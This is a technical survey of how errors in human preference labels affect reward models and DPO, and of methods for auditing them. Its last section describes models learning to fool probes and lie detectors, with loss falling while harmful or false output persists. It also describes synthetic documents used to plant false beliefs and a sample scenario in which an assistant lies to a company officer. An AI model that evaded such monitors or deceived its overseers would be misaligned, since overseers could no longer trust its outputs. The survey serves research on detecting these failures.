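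The correction needs more data, because wrong labels add noise to training. In a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that at an error rate of e, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At low error rates, collecting more comparisons could well be cheaper than an audit.

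In the main test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue film reviews positively, with 40% of the preference labels reversed. A sentiment classifier gave the continuations an average score of 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. The test was favourable because the researchers set the error rate themselves and had removed the close pairs.

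Developers rarely know the error rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need for it by using a symmetric loss. If z is the score gap in favour of the labelled response, a loss ℓ is symmetric when ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. The expected loss under random errors is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

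Because eK is fixed, the scores that minimise this loss also minimise ℓ(z) on clean labels, whatever e is. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), is symmetric, with K equal to 1. The usual logarithmic loss isn't, since its two terms add up to 1.39 at a gap of zero and 2.25 at a gap of 2. However, a symmetric loss guarantees only the order of the responses, not the sizes of the gaps. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough to improve on the starting model.

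They also show that if raters make more errors when the better response is in one position than in the other, shuffling the order replaces the two error rates with a single average. But shuffling can't fix another case they mention, a rater who always favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's. A model can still recognise GPT-4's style, and such labels contain no information about when GPT-3.5 did better.

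### When errors depend on the content

The derivation of robust DPO uses the same e for every pair. If the true error rate for a particular pair is e′, the expected loss becomes

$$\frac{(1-e-e')\,L(A,B) + (e'-e)\,L(B,A)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose raters never err on five sixths of the pairs, and on the rest choose a persuasive falsehood 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 10%, so the developer sets e to 0.1. On the pairs with falsehoods, the loss gives the correct order a weight of 0.375 and the wrong order 0.625, so the model learns to prefer the falsehood. Knowing the average error rate doesn't prevent this, because most labels on those pairs are wrong.

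Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested robust DPO on errors that depend on content by reversing labels according to features of the responses, such as length. They compared several methods with their own, FA-DPO, which estimates a separate error probability for each pair and so is closer to an audit than to leaving the labels alone. A pair with an estimated probability of 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 FA-DPO trains on the reversed label. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback for a model with 1 billion parameters.

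| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels reversed, robust DPO did worse than guessing. The test suits FA-DPO, because a logistic formula decided which labels to reverse and FA-DPO fits a logistic formula to find them. The quality of the models' text also didn't closely match their accuracy. On UltraFeedback, the DPO model beat its starting point in 67% of comparisons with no labels reversed and 64% with 40% reversed. On HH-Golden, that win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

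A method can cope with such errors without estimating their rates. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports better accuracy than dedicated noise-robust methods under both random and length-dependent reversals, without modelling the errors. Still, the argument that errors cancel out applies only to slips, not to systematic errors.

### Labels that don't reflect a stable preference

Some labels are neither right nor wrong, because the rater had no settled view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used embeddings to find near-identical items rated by the same person, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of the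 repeats in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure is probably too high because more than half of those comparisons involved prompts that differed in meaning. Among the prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the repeated ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

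In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and response. The researchers sorted them by probable cause:

| Cause | Share | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
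| Fault in the task or its execution | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 2% | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Keep, and allow for differing views |

None of these treatments reverses the label. If a rater has no preference between two greetings, the reversed label is as arbitrary as the original. However, these percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and the raters scored single items. Someone whose scores drift by 20 points might still rank two responses the same way every time.

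In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would change some close verdicts, and the study doesn't show whether filtering produces a better reward model. But if inconsistent raters are more lenient, their ratings won't average out to the consistent raters' view, which weakens the argument for leaving the labels alone.

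### Choice blindness

Wu's experiment with swapped choices raises a similar doubt about how firmly raters hold their preferences. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and gave written reasons for some of their choices on a separate page. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

The written reasons suggest that people hadn't simply adopted the new choice. In 35% of the swapped trials, the reason fitted the person's original choice, and in another 36% it was too vague to fit either response. In 21%, the reason fitted the new choice. In one of these trials, a participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

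This isn't evidence that 91% of labels are arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so people had to notice the swap from memory, and some may have noticed without objecting. Wu also didn't test whether people would make the same choice if they saw both responses again.

### How an audit can erase a minority view

Other labels reflect a stable preference that most raters don't share. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

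Suppose that 80 of 100 users vote against including the grant information and 20 vote for it. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20, who need it, and inconveniences each of the other 80 by one point, including it has an average benefit of 1.2 points. Comparisons record only which response each user preferred, not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by how often they would beat the alternatives across all raters, a voting rule called the Borda count. The model therefore scores the response with the grant information lower even before any audit.

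An audit makes this worse because it flags all 20 votes for the grant. On a dataset of pairs like this one, a well-fitted model gives the majority's choice a probability of 80%. That is above the confident-learning threshold, the average probability given to the recorded label, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The next table shows what a reward model learns under each treatment.

| Treatment of the 20 votes | Learned probability of the majority's choice | Learned gap |
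|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 80% | 1.4 |
| Keep them, with a robust loss set to 10% errors | 88% | 1.9 |
| Soften each one to an even split | 90% | 2.2 |
| Drop them | 100% | No limit |
| Reverse them | 100% | No limit |

Reversing the votes removes every sign that anyone wanted the information, although none of the 20 students made a mistake. Dropping them has the same effect on what the model learns about this choice. Robust DPO also works against the minority, because it treats some of their votes as errors. With its error rate set to 20%, it would push the probability to 100%. The two arguments for leaving labels alone therefore conflict to some extent, because the second is for preserving the same disagreement that a correction for random errors discounts.

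### Modelling the spread of judgements

Distributional preference learning keeps the disagreement by giving each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each response. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Take two responses whose average scores differ by 1. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. From a single pair, the model can't tell whether a 64% split reflects a small difference in quality or a wide spread of opinion. Comparisons with other responses help, because a response that divides raters will lose to some weak responses and beat some strong ones.

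Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They didn't give the model the criterion used for each pair. The text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness pairs and 53% for one trained on both. The drop to 53% shows that the model detected the conflict between the two criteria.

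A developer can also score each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike. The researchers tested this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so for 13%, and was about as accurate as the ordinary model on ordinary questions about helpfulness. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the figure was 32%, so the improvement came from scoring near the bottom of the range.

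Auditors still can't use the method alone to identify wrong labels, because careless raters widen the spread just as differences in values do. A person has to read the pairs with wide spreads to find out why the raters disagreed.

### Gentler treatments for disputed labels

Auditors can accept much of this and change what they do with flagged pairs, for example by treating disputed pairs as ties. However, the tie weights in PLC-DPO barely distinguished split pairs from unanimous ones. A tie is also a poor description of the grant example, in which every user had a clear preference, though it fits the two greetings better.

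Softening a label loses less information than reversing it. In the grant example, softening leaves the minority with a tenth of the total weight, half their original share. If several people have rated the same pair, the developer can do better by using the split in their ratings as the label. Taking the soft label from a reward model would bring back the problem, because the model's estimate could replace the raters' views.

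Which votes get flagged also depends on the detector. A model that predicts the majority's choice will tend to flag minority votes, whatever they are about. A falsehood probe should not flag a vote for accurate information about grants. But a probe for a vaguer fault can still flag contested cases. For example, the probe for harmful compliance ranked a pair involving a satirical poem about a public figure among its top five.

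The most direct reply is to ask the original rater again, showing both responses side by side and hiding the earlier answer. A rater who switches probably made a slip or had no firm view, so the developer can soften or drop the label. If the rater makes the same choice, the developer has good reason not to treat it as a slip. Asking again is expensive, but the developer needs to do it only for flagged pairs and a small random sample for comparison. Screening out inconsistent raters in advance is unlikely to work, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted little or none of the inconsistency.

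Language models aren't an easy substitute for the original raters. Wu had models choose between responses, then told them the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%. A developer who uses a model as a reviewer should therefore hide the audit's verdict from it as well.

Asking a rater the question again, however carefully, can't reveal an error that the rater sincerely believes. Someone who thinks people use only a tenth of their brains will probably choose the same false response both times.

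## Whether a model can detect errors that most raters share

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one response repeats a myth and the other corrects it, and raters choose the myth in 800 of them. A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict that raters will choose the myth 80% of the time. A disagreement audit then flags the 200 correct labels because they contradict this prediction. Reversing them makes all 1,000 labels wrong, and dropping them leaves only the 800 wrong ones.

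If raters had chosen the correction 800 times, the same audit would have flagged the 200 mistakes, and reversing them would have corrected them all. A disagreement audit shifts the labels for each kind of pair towards the response that most raters chose, so it removes slips but makes shared mistakes unanimous. In a larger dataset, the corrected slips can hide the new errors. The table shows the effect of adding 9,000 ordinary pairs, 5% of them with slips, if the audit catches every label that goes against the majority.

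| | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ordinary pairs | 450 | 0 |
| 1,000 pairs with a myth | 800 | 1,000 |
| Whole dataset | 1,250 | 1,000 |

The total falls by a fifth, so a developer who had experts check a random sample of labels before and after would probably see an improvement. But on the myth pairs, nothing now stops the reward model from widening the gap in favour of the myth.

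When most raters share an error, adding raters makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. If each of five raters independently has an 80% chance of picking the myth, the majority picks it 94% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* similarly argues that the effects of stress can survive averaging across independent raters if those effects lean in one direction. Held-out predictions, as in confident learning, don't help either, because the held-out pairs contain the same mistake.

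The labels on the myth pairs could mean that the correction is better and 80% of raters are wrong, or that the myth is better and 20% are wrong. Both explanations predict the same labels, so an audit needs information beyond the labels to choose between them. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that error rates that vary between examples usually can't be identified from noisy labels alone.

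### A small set of trusted labels

One source is a small "anchor" set that experts have labelled carefully. Pan and colleagues use such a set to estimate how often raters err on each response. Their method works with ratings of single responses, such as likes, instead of pairs. Write μ for the chance that a good response gets a bad rating and ν for the chance that a bad response gets a good one. With r = 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, the method replaces each rating with

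$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1, a good rating becomes 1.5 and a bad one becomes −0.17. Good responses get good ratings 70% of the time, so their corrected ratings average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, which is 1. The corrected ratings of bad responses average 0.

A network estimates μ and ν for each response. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected ratings look like the trusted ones on responses with similar embeddings. Optimal transport measures how similar the two sets are by the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. Pan and colleagues then train the reward model with a loss much like robust DPO's, but with separate error rates for each response.

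The method requires the error rates μ and ν to add up to less than 1, so good responses must still get good ratings more often than bad responses do. It could work with users who like 20% of true answers and 10% of false ones, even though most ratings of true answers would be wrong. It wouldn't work in the myth example if users like 20% of true answers and 80% of false ones, because both error rates are 0.8 and add up to 1.6.

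Fitting a probe to the trusted set avoids this restriction because the probe doesn't use the raters' labels. But experts can usually label only cases that are easy to check, and the probe then has to work on harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by fitting a probe to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and then using it on harder material.

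The researchers prompted the model to judge whether comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. The probe's answers matched the comments' political leaning better than their accuracy. The trusted set consisted of statements about numbers, which have no political leaning, so the probe could not learn from it to separate leaning from accuracy. A probe fitted to easy facts could similarly fail on preference pairs by responding to whether an answer agrees with the user instead of whether it is correct.

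The number-trained probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.87. No method trained on unlabeled commands exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.67. Easy trusted examples can therefore help when errors are rare, but the developer needs some hard examples to check whether they helped.

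The trusted set also has to include the kind of pair that raters get wrong. If the 1,000 myth pairs are part of a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to 5%. A developer who already suspects a particular mistake can add examples of it.

### Influence functions

An influence function connects a trusted set to individual labels by estimating how the reward model's performance on the set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this older statistical tool to preference data. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on a pair. Giving pair i an extra weight ε changes the best parameters to

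$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{d}\ell(d;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(d_i;\theta)$$

The rate at which they change as ε moves away from zero is −H⁻¹∇ℓ(dᵢ). The gradient ∇ℓ(dᵢ) is the direction in which the pair's loss rises fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves, and so how far a given push moves the parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the trusted set gives the pair's influence:

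$$\mathcal I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, H is 0.5, the pair's gradient is −0.2 and the trusted set's gradient is 0.3. The influence is −0.3 × (−0.2) / 0.5 = 0.12. Training on the pair raises the parameter, which raises the loss on the trusted set, so a positive influence means the pair is harmful.

In the myth example, suppose that the trusted set contains some similar pairs with correct labels. The reward model orders these pairs wrongly, so its loss on them would fall if it scored corrections higher. The 200 correct labels raise the scores of corrections and so get negative influences, while the 800 wrong labels lower those scores and get positive influences. The signs therefore separate the correct labels from the wrong ones, even though most of the labels are wrong.

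The sizes of the influences are less helpful. The model predicts the wrong labels, so each one pulls with a force of only 0.2, and each correct one with 0.8. If the pairs are otherwise alike, a wrong label's influence is a quarter as large as a correct one's. Slips elsewhere in the dataset, which contradict what the model has learned, could easily outrank the shared mistake, so a developer who reviewed only the top of the list might miss it.

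### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues fine-tuned 42 million parameters, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an existing approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{d}\left(I - \frac{v_d v_d^{\top}}{\lambda + v_d^{\top}v_d}\right)$$

Here v_d is the gradient for pair d, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Inverting a matrix built from a single gradient is easy, so DataInf averages many easy inverses instead of inverting one huge average. Write g for the trusted set's gradient. The influence then needs only dot products between gradients:

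$$\mathcal I(d_i) \approx -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{d}\left(g\cdot v_i - \frac{(g\cdot v_d)(v_d\cdot v_i)}{\lambda + v_d\cdot v_d}\right)$$

Storing the gradients for 100,000 pairs would still take 15.6 terabytes. The researchers therefore compressed each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each one by +1 or −1 at random, dividing them into 65,536 bins and adding up each bin. To see why dot products survive this, take a bin that holds two entries from each of two gradients, with random signs s₁ and s₂:

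$$(s_1a_1+s_2a_2)(s_1b_1+s_2b_2) = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + s_1s_2(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)$$

The first two terms are the correct dot product, and the last averages to zero because s₁s₂ is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Compression cut the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influences then took 92 seconds, while DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The compressed and uncompressed influences had correlations of 0.93 to 0.94.

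### Detecting length and sycophancy bias

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second set of 15,000 pairs, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour more sycophantic responses, as scored by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on each set.

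The trusted sets were built from the original raters' preferences, not from expert labels. For length, the researchers used 2,629 validation pairs in which the raters had preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, they used 171 in which the raters had preferred the less sycophantic response. These sets in effect gave the method the direction of the bias it was meant to detect.

The table gives the AUROC for finding the reversed labels.

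| Signal | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty about the pair | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the average activations of the trusted pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the activations of the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Flagging low-confidence labels is a form of disagreement audit, and it did little better than guessing. The two activation methods also had the trusted pairs, and the researchers used the layer that worked best for them, so trusted data isn't enough on its own.

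Even the influence scores are too weak to use for reversing labels automatically. At the threshold that catches 80% of the labels reversed for length, the false positive rate is 34%. The researchers had reversed about one in seven of the labels flagged at that threshold, compared with one in fifteen in the whole set. For sycophancy, the false positive rate at that threshold is 51%.

The researchers also reversed the labels with the most harmful influences and retrained the model. In the length test, reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 50% to 64% on pairs where the preferred response was shorter, but lowered it from 45% to 38% on pairs where the preferred response was longer. Weighted by group size, accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, so neither the original model nor the retrained one did better than guessing. The choice of trusted pairs may therefore replace one length preference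 with the opposite one. In the sycophancy test, weighted accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, which looks like a real improvement.

A survey of the original labels is more informative because the researchers didn't create the mistakes in them. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged pairs without seeing the labels.

| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
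| 100 random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Reversing the 100 most harmful of the 15,000 labels in the length test would fix 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only nine. Sending those 100 to reviewers makes more sense, because they would find more than three times as many errors as in a random sample of the same size.

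### When the trusted set has the same bias

Min and colleagues repeated the length test with trusted pairs in which the longer response had won. The AUROC fell to 0.202, so the method scored most of the reversed labels as less harmful than the untouched ones. An anchor set that shares the raters' bias reverses the detector's ranking, and the developer could not tell this from the scores alone. A set made from HelpSteer2, with different prompts and newer responses, gave an AUROC of 0.620 even though its winning responses were shorter. The size of the anchor set mattered less, because about 50 suitable pairs gave most of the benefit.

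Most labels in these tests were still the original ones, so the tests don't cover mistakes that most raters make. Another experiment comes closer by simulating an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. Both judged responses using the same human scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weighted the scores differently. Alice penalised verbosity, while Bob rewarded it. Bob agreed with Alice on about 73% of pairs, and because he followed a fixed rule, he made the same kind of mistake every time.

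The researchers measured how much each of Bob's 8,218 labels affected a reward model's loss on 432 pairs labelled by Alice. They split his labels into a more harmful half and a less harmful half, then fitted new weights to separate the two. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, whereas methods based on distances between activations lowered it. This is encouraging for consistent errors, but the setting was simple, with four scores explaining every judgement, and the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

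### Judges trained on other data

A reward model trained elsewhere needs no trusted labels, but it must not share the raters' mistake. As with a probe, replacing all 1,000 labels on the myth pairs with its labels reduces the errors if it is right more often than the raters, who are right on 20% of these pairs. But a reward model trained on the new labels will still learn to prefer the myth unless the outside model is right more than half the time.

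The model used to train Claude 2 preferred the falsehood for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. An outside model with the same error rate would cut the errors from 800 to 450. A small majority of the labels would then favour the correction, and the learned gap in its favour would be only 0.2.

Min and colleagues compared the influence method with two outside judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at finding biased labels. They showed each model three examples and asked which of two responses was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, the influence method's true positive rate was higher than GPT-4o's by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and higher than Gemini's by 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. GPT-4o came close on length without a large trusted set, which makes it a reasonable inexpensive option for that bias, but it was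 worse at catching sycophancy.

Combining an outside model with the raters doesn't reliably remove errors either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if both sources are biased, no mixture of them will generally converge on the right answer, however much data there is. It may be more useful to group pairs by topic and look for groups where the outside model's preferences differ from most of the labels, because a shared mistake should affect a whole group, while slips should be scattered across topics. Such a group could also reflect a legitimate taste, so a person with access to reliable sources would have to read the pairs in it.

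### Concepts from before the labels

A language model learns about truth and helpfulness from ordinary text before it sees any preference labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a way to use those concepts without human labels. Their algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It looks for labels that the model can predict from all the others and that don't contradict each other, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The score for a set of labels D is

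$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The idea is that labels following one concept the model understands are easier to predict than labels mixing several.

The most relevant result is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model with 70 billion parameters did as well with these labels as with the correct ones. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, the model did better with these labels than with labels from crowd-workers. However, the answer key for those comparisons was the majority vote of four people, so it couldn't expose a mistake that most people share. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, the algorithm reached 80% accuracy and five human annotators reached 60%. The annotators were unreliable, but they weren't wrong most of the time.

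The algorithm fails when the model has no matching concept. Wen and colleagues built a dataset that always labeled the poem mentioning the sun as the better one, and the algorithm did no better than guessing. An audit based on this approach might therefore flag labels as errors when raters were following a house style the developer had asked them to apply.

Such a method can also pick out the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues edited maths problems so that a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' algorithm that requires less computation, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The distraction that hurt these methods most was a form of flattery, which is a common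 shared bias in preference data.

Combining unlabelled examples with the easy trusted statements only partly helped. The methods' predictions were also about as confident for political opinions as for maths, so an audit that used them could mistake contested pairs for errors.

### Whether the right answer survives wrong labels

Early results gave some reason to hope that a model trained on wrong labels still represents the right answer internally. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues searched activations for a direction that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The resulting probe stayed accurate even when prompts led the model to answer wrongly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) began work on "quirky" models, which researchers train to make systematic mistakes. Probes could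 recover correct answers from such models when their outputs were wrong, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026).

Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, also found that the student could outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student whose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the usual explanation is that the labels bring out what the student already represents. But Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong students can also learn the teacher's errors. They warn that simply filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions and weaken the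 student on hard ones.

Probes may also reveal less hidden knowledge than they appear to. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that recovered the right answer to a sum when the model gave a wrong one, but the probes might have learned to do the sum themselves from the numbers in the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most apparent hidden knowledge to poor calibration in the step that turns activations into an answer. Once this was corrected, probes improved the AUROC by only 0.008 to 0.076. A developer should therefore recalibrate the model's own answers before spending money on a probe.

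The most direct evidence against relying on activations is in *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). For each of 24 false claims, they trained a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the claim, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In most cases, the model used the claim in related tasks and defended it when another model pointed out contradictions.

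The researchers then fitted a truth probe to unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the false claims. For all but the most absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the correct version as false, so an audit using it would have flagged the raters who were right.

Stricter probes did better. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and fitted probes to tell true from false, testing each probe on a claim left out of its fitting. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including three of the five false claims about events from before the model's original training ended. They may also have relied on quirks of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

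Training on preference labels may damage a model's knowledge less than training on 40,000 documents, because it rewards one response over another without repeatedly stating a fact. The developer can avoid this risk by running the probe on a copy of the model saved before preference training, since the raters' labels can't have affected that copy.

A model's internals are no help if the text it learned from contains the same error as the raters' judgments. A plausible falsehood that many documents repeat and few correct may look the same as a true claim in the activations. The myth that people use only a tenth of their brains is probably easy to detect, because so many sources debunk it. With a less familiar misconception, a falsehood probe could miss the same error the raters missed, and so could an outside reward model built from similar text. Someone would then have to check the claim against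 the original evidence to find the error.

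## Whether training on audited labels teaches a model to fool the detector

Every detector misses some errors. If training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of response where the detector misses errors, the number of flags falls while the errors continue, and the developer may mistake this for an improvement. How likely training is to have this effect depends on how it uses the detector's judgements.

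### Four routes from the detector to the model

A developer can put the probe's score directly into the training loss, so that every update changes the model's weights in whatever way lowers the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes tests of this on models that comply with harmful requests. For a single linear probe, the score of an activation vector h is z(h) = w·h + b, which is positive when the probe classifies the text as harmful. The loss is max(0, 1 + z), so a score of 3 gives a loss of 4, and the loss reaches zero once the score falls to −1. A small shift of the activations in one direction is enough to do this:

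$$z\left(h - \frac{4w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right) = z(h) - 4$$

The shift doesn't have to make the text less harmful. With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the average harmfulness of the responses stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the model's current activations, harmfulness fell much further, but many responses became disrupted text instead of refusals.

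The internal reward described earlier involves training a model on-policy against a frozen probe. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can raise its score only by changing the text it writes. The reward probes that Prasad and colleagues used still selected good corrections after such training, but a model can also learn to write text that scores higher than its quality warrants, as in the Stanford project on arithmetic puzzles.

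In the third route, the developer audits a dataset, fits a reward model to the audited labels and trains the model on-policy with that reward model. The detector never scores the new responses. However, if the labels still contain enough rater errors that the detector missed, the reward model can learn to score responses like the wrongly preferred ones highly, and the model can then learn to produce more of them.

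With DPO on a fixed audited dataset, nothing scores the model's new responses at all.

| Route | What scores new responses | How training could exploit the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Loss through the activations | The probe, reading the model's own activations | By changing the activations or the text |
| On-policy training on a frozen probe | The probe, reading a frozen copy | By changing the text |
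| On-policy training on a reward model fitted to audited labels | The reward model | By changing the text, if the reward model has learned what the detector misses |
| DPO on a fixed audited dataset | Nothing | Only through patterns already in the labels |

### One audit and many

In a fixed dataset, every response has been written and checked by the detector before training begins. DPO changes how likely the model is to write similar text, but it doesn't involve testing new wordings, so the model has no chance to adapt to the detector. However, if the audit misses persuasive falsehoods that raters preferred, DPO will teach the model to write more text like them.

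Many developers train a model, collect labels on its new responses and train again, which gives the model a chance to adapt. Suppose 90% of a model's false answers are of a kind the detector catches 95% of the time, and the other 10% are of a kind it catches 20% of the time. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model's false answers have the same mix as those the detector missed in the round before.

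| Round | Share of false answers that are hard to detect | Overall true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 64% | 47% |
| 3 | 97% | 23% |

After two rounds of selection, the unchanged detector catches fewer than a quarter of the false answers. Real training would probably shift the mix more slowly, and the total number of false answers might also fall, since the audit corrects some labels in each round. Even so, a true positive rate measured on the first dataset isn't a reliable guide to the rate on later ones.

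### A test with simulated raters

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compares on-policy training with DPO on the same audited labels.

Cundy and Gleave used language models to write about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question and two possible responses, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They call the contradictory response a lie. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and one response admits the incident while the other denies it.

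Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to build the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept another 5% for the final evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. It could catch 80% of lies with a false positive rate of about 1%, but catching more than 99% pushed the false positive rate above 10%. They could move the threshold to test how training depends on the true positive rate.

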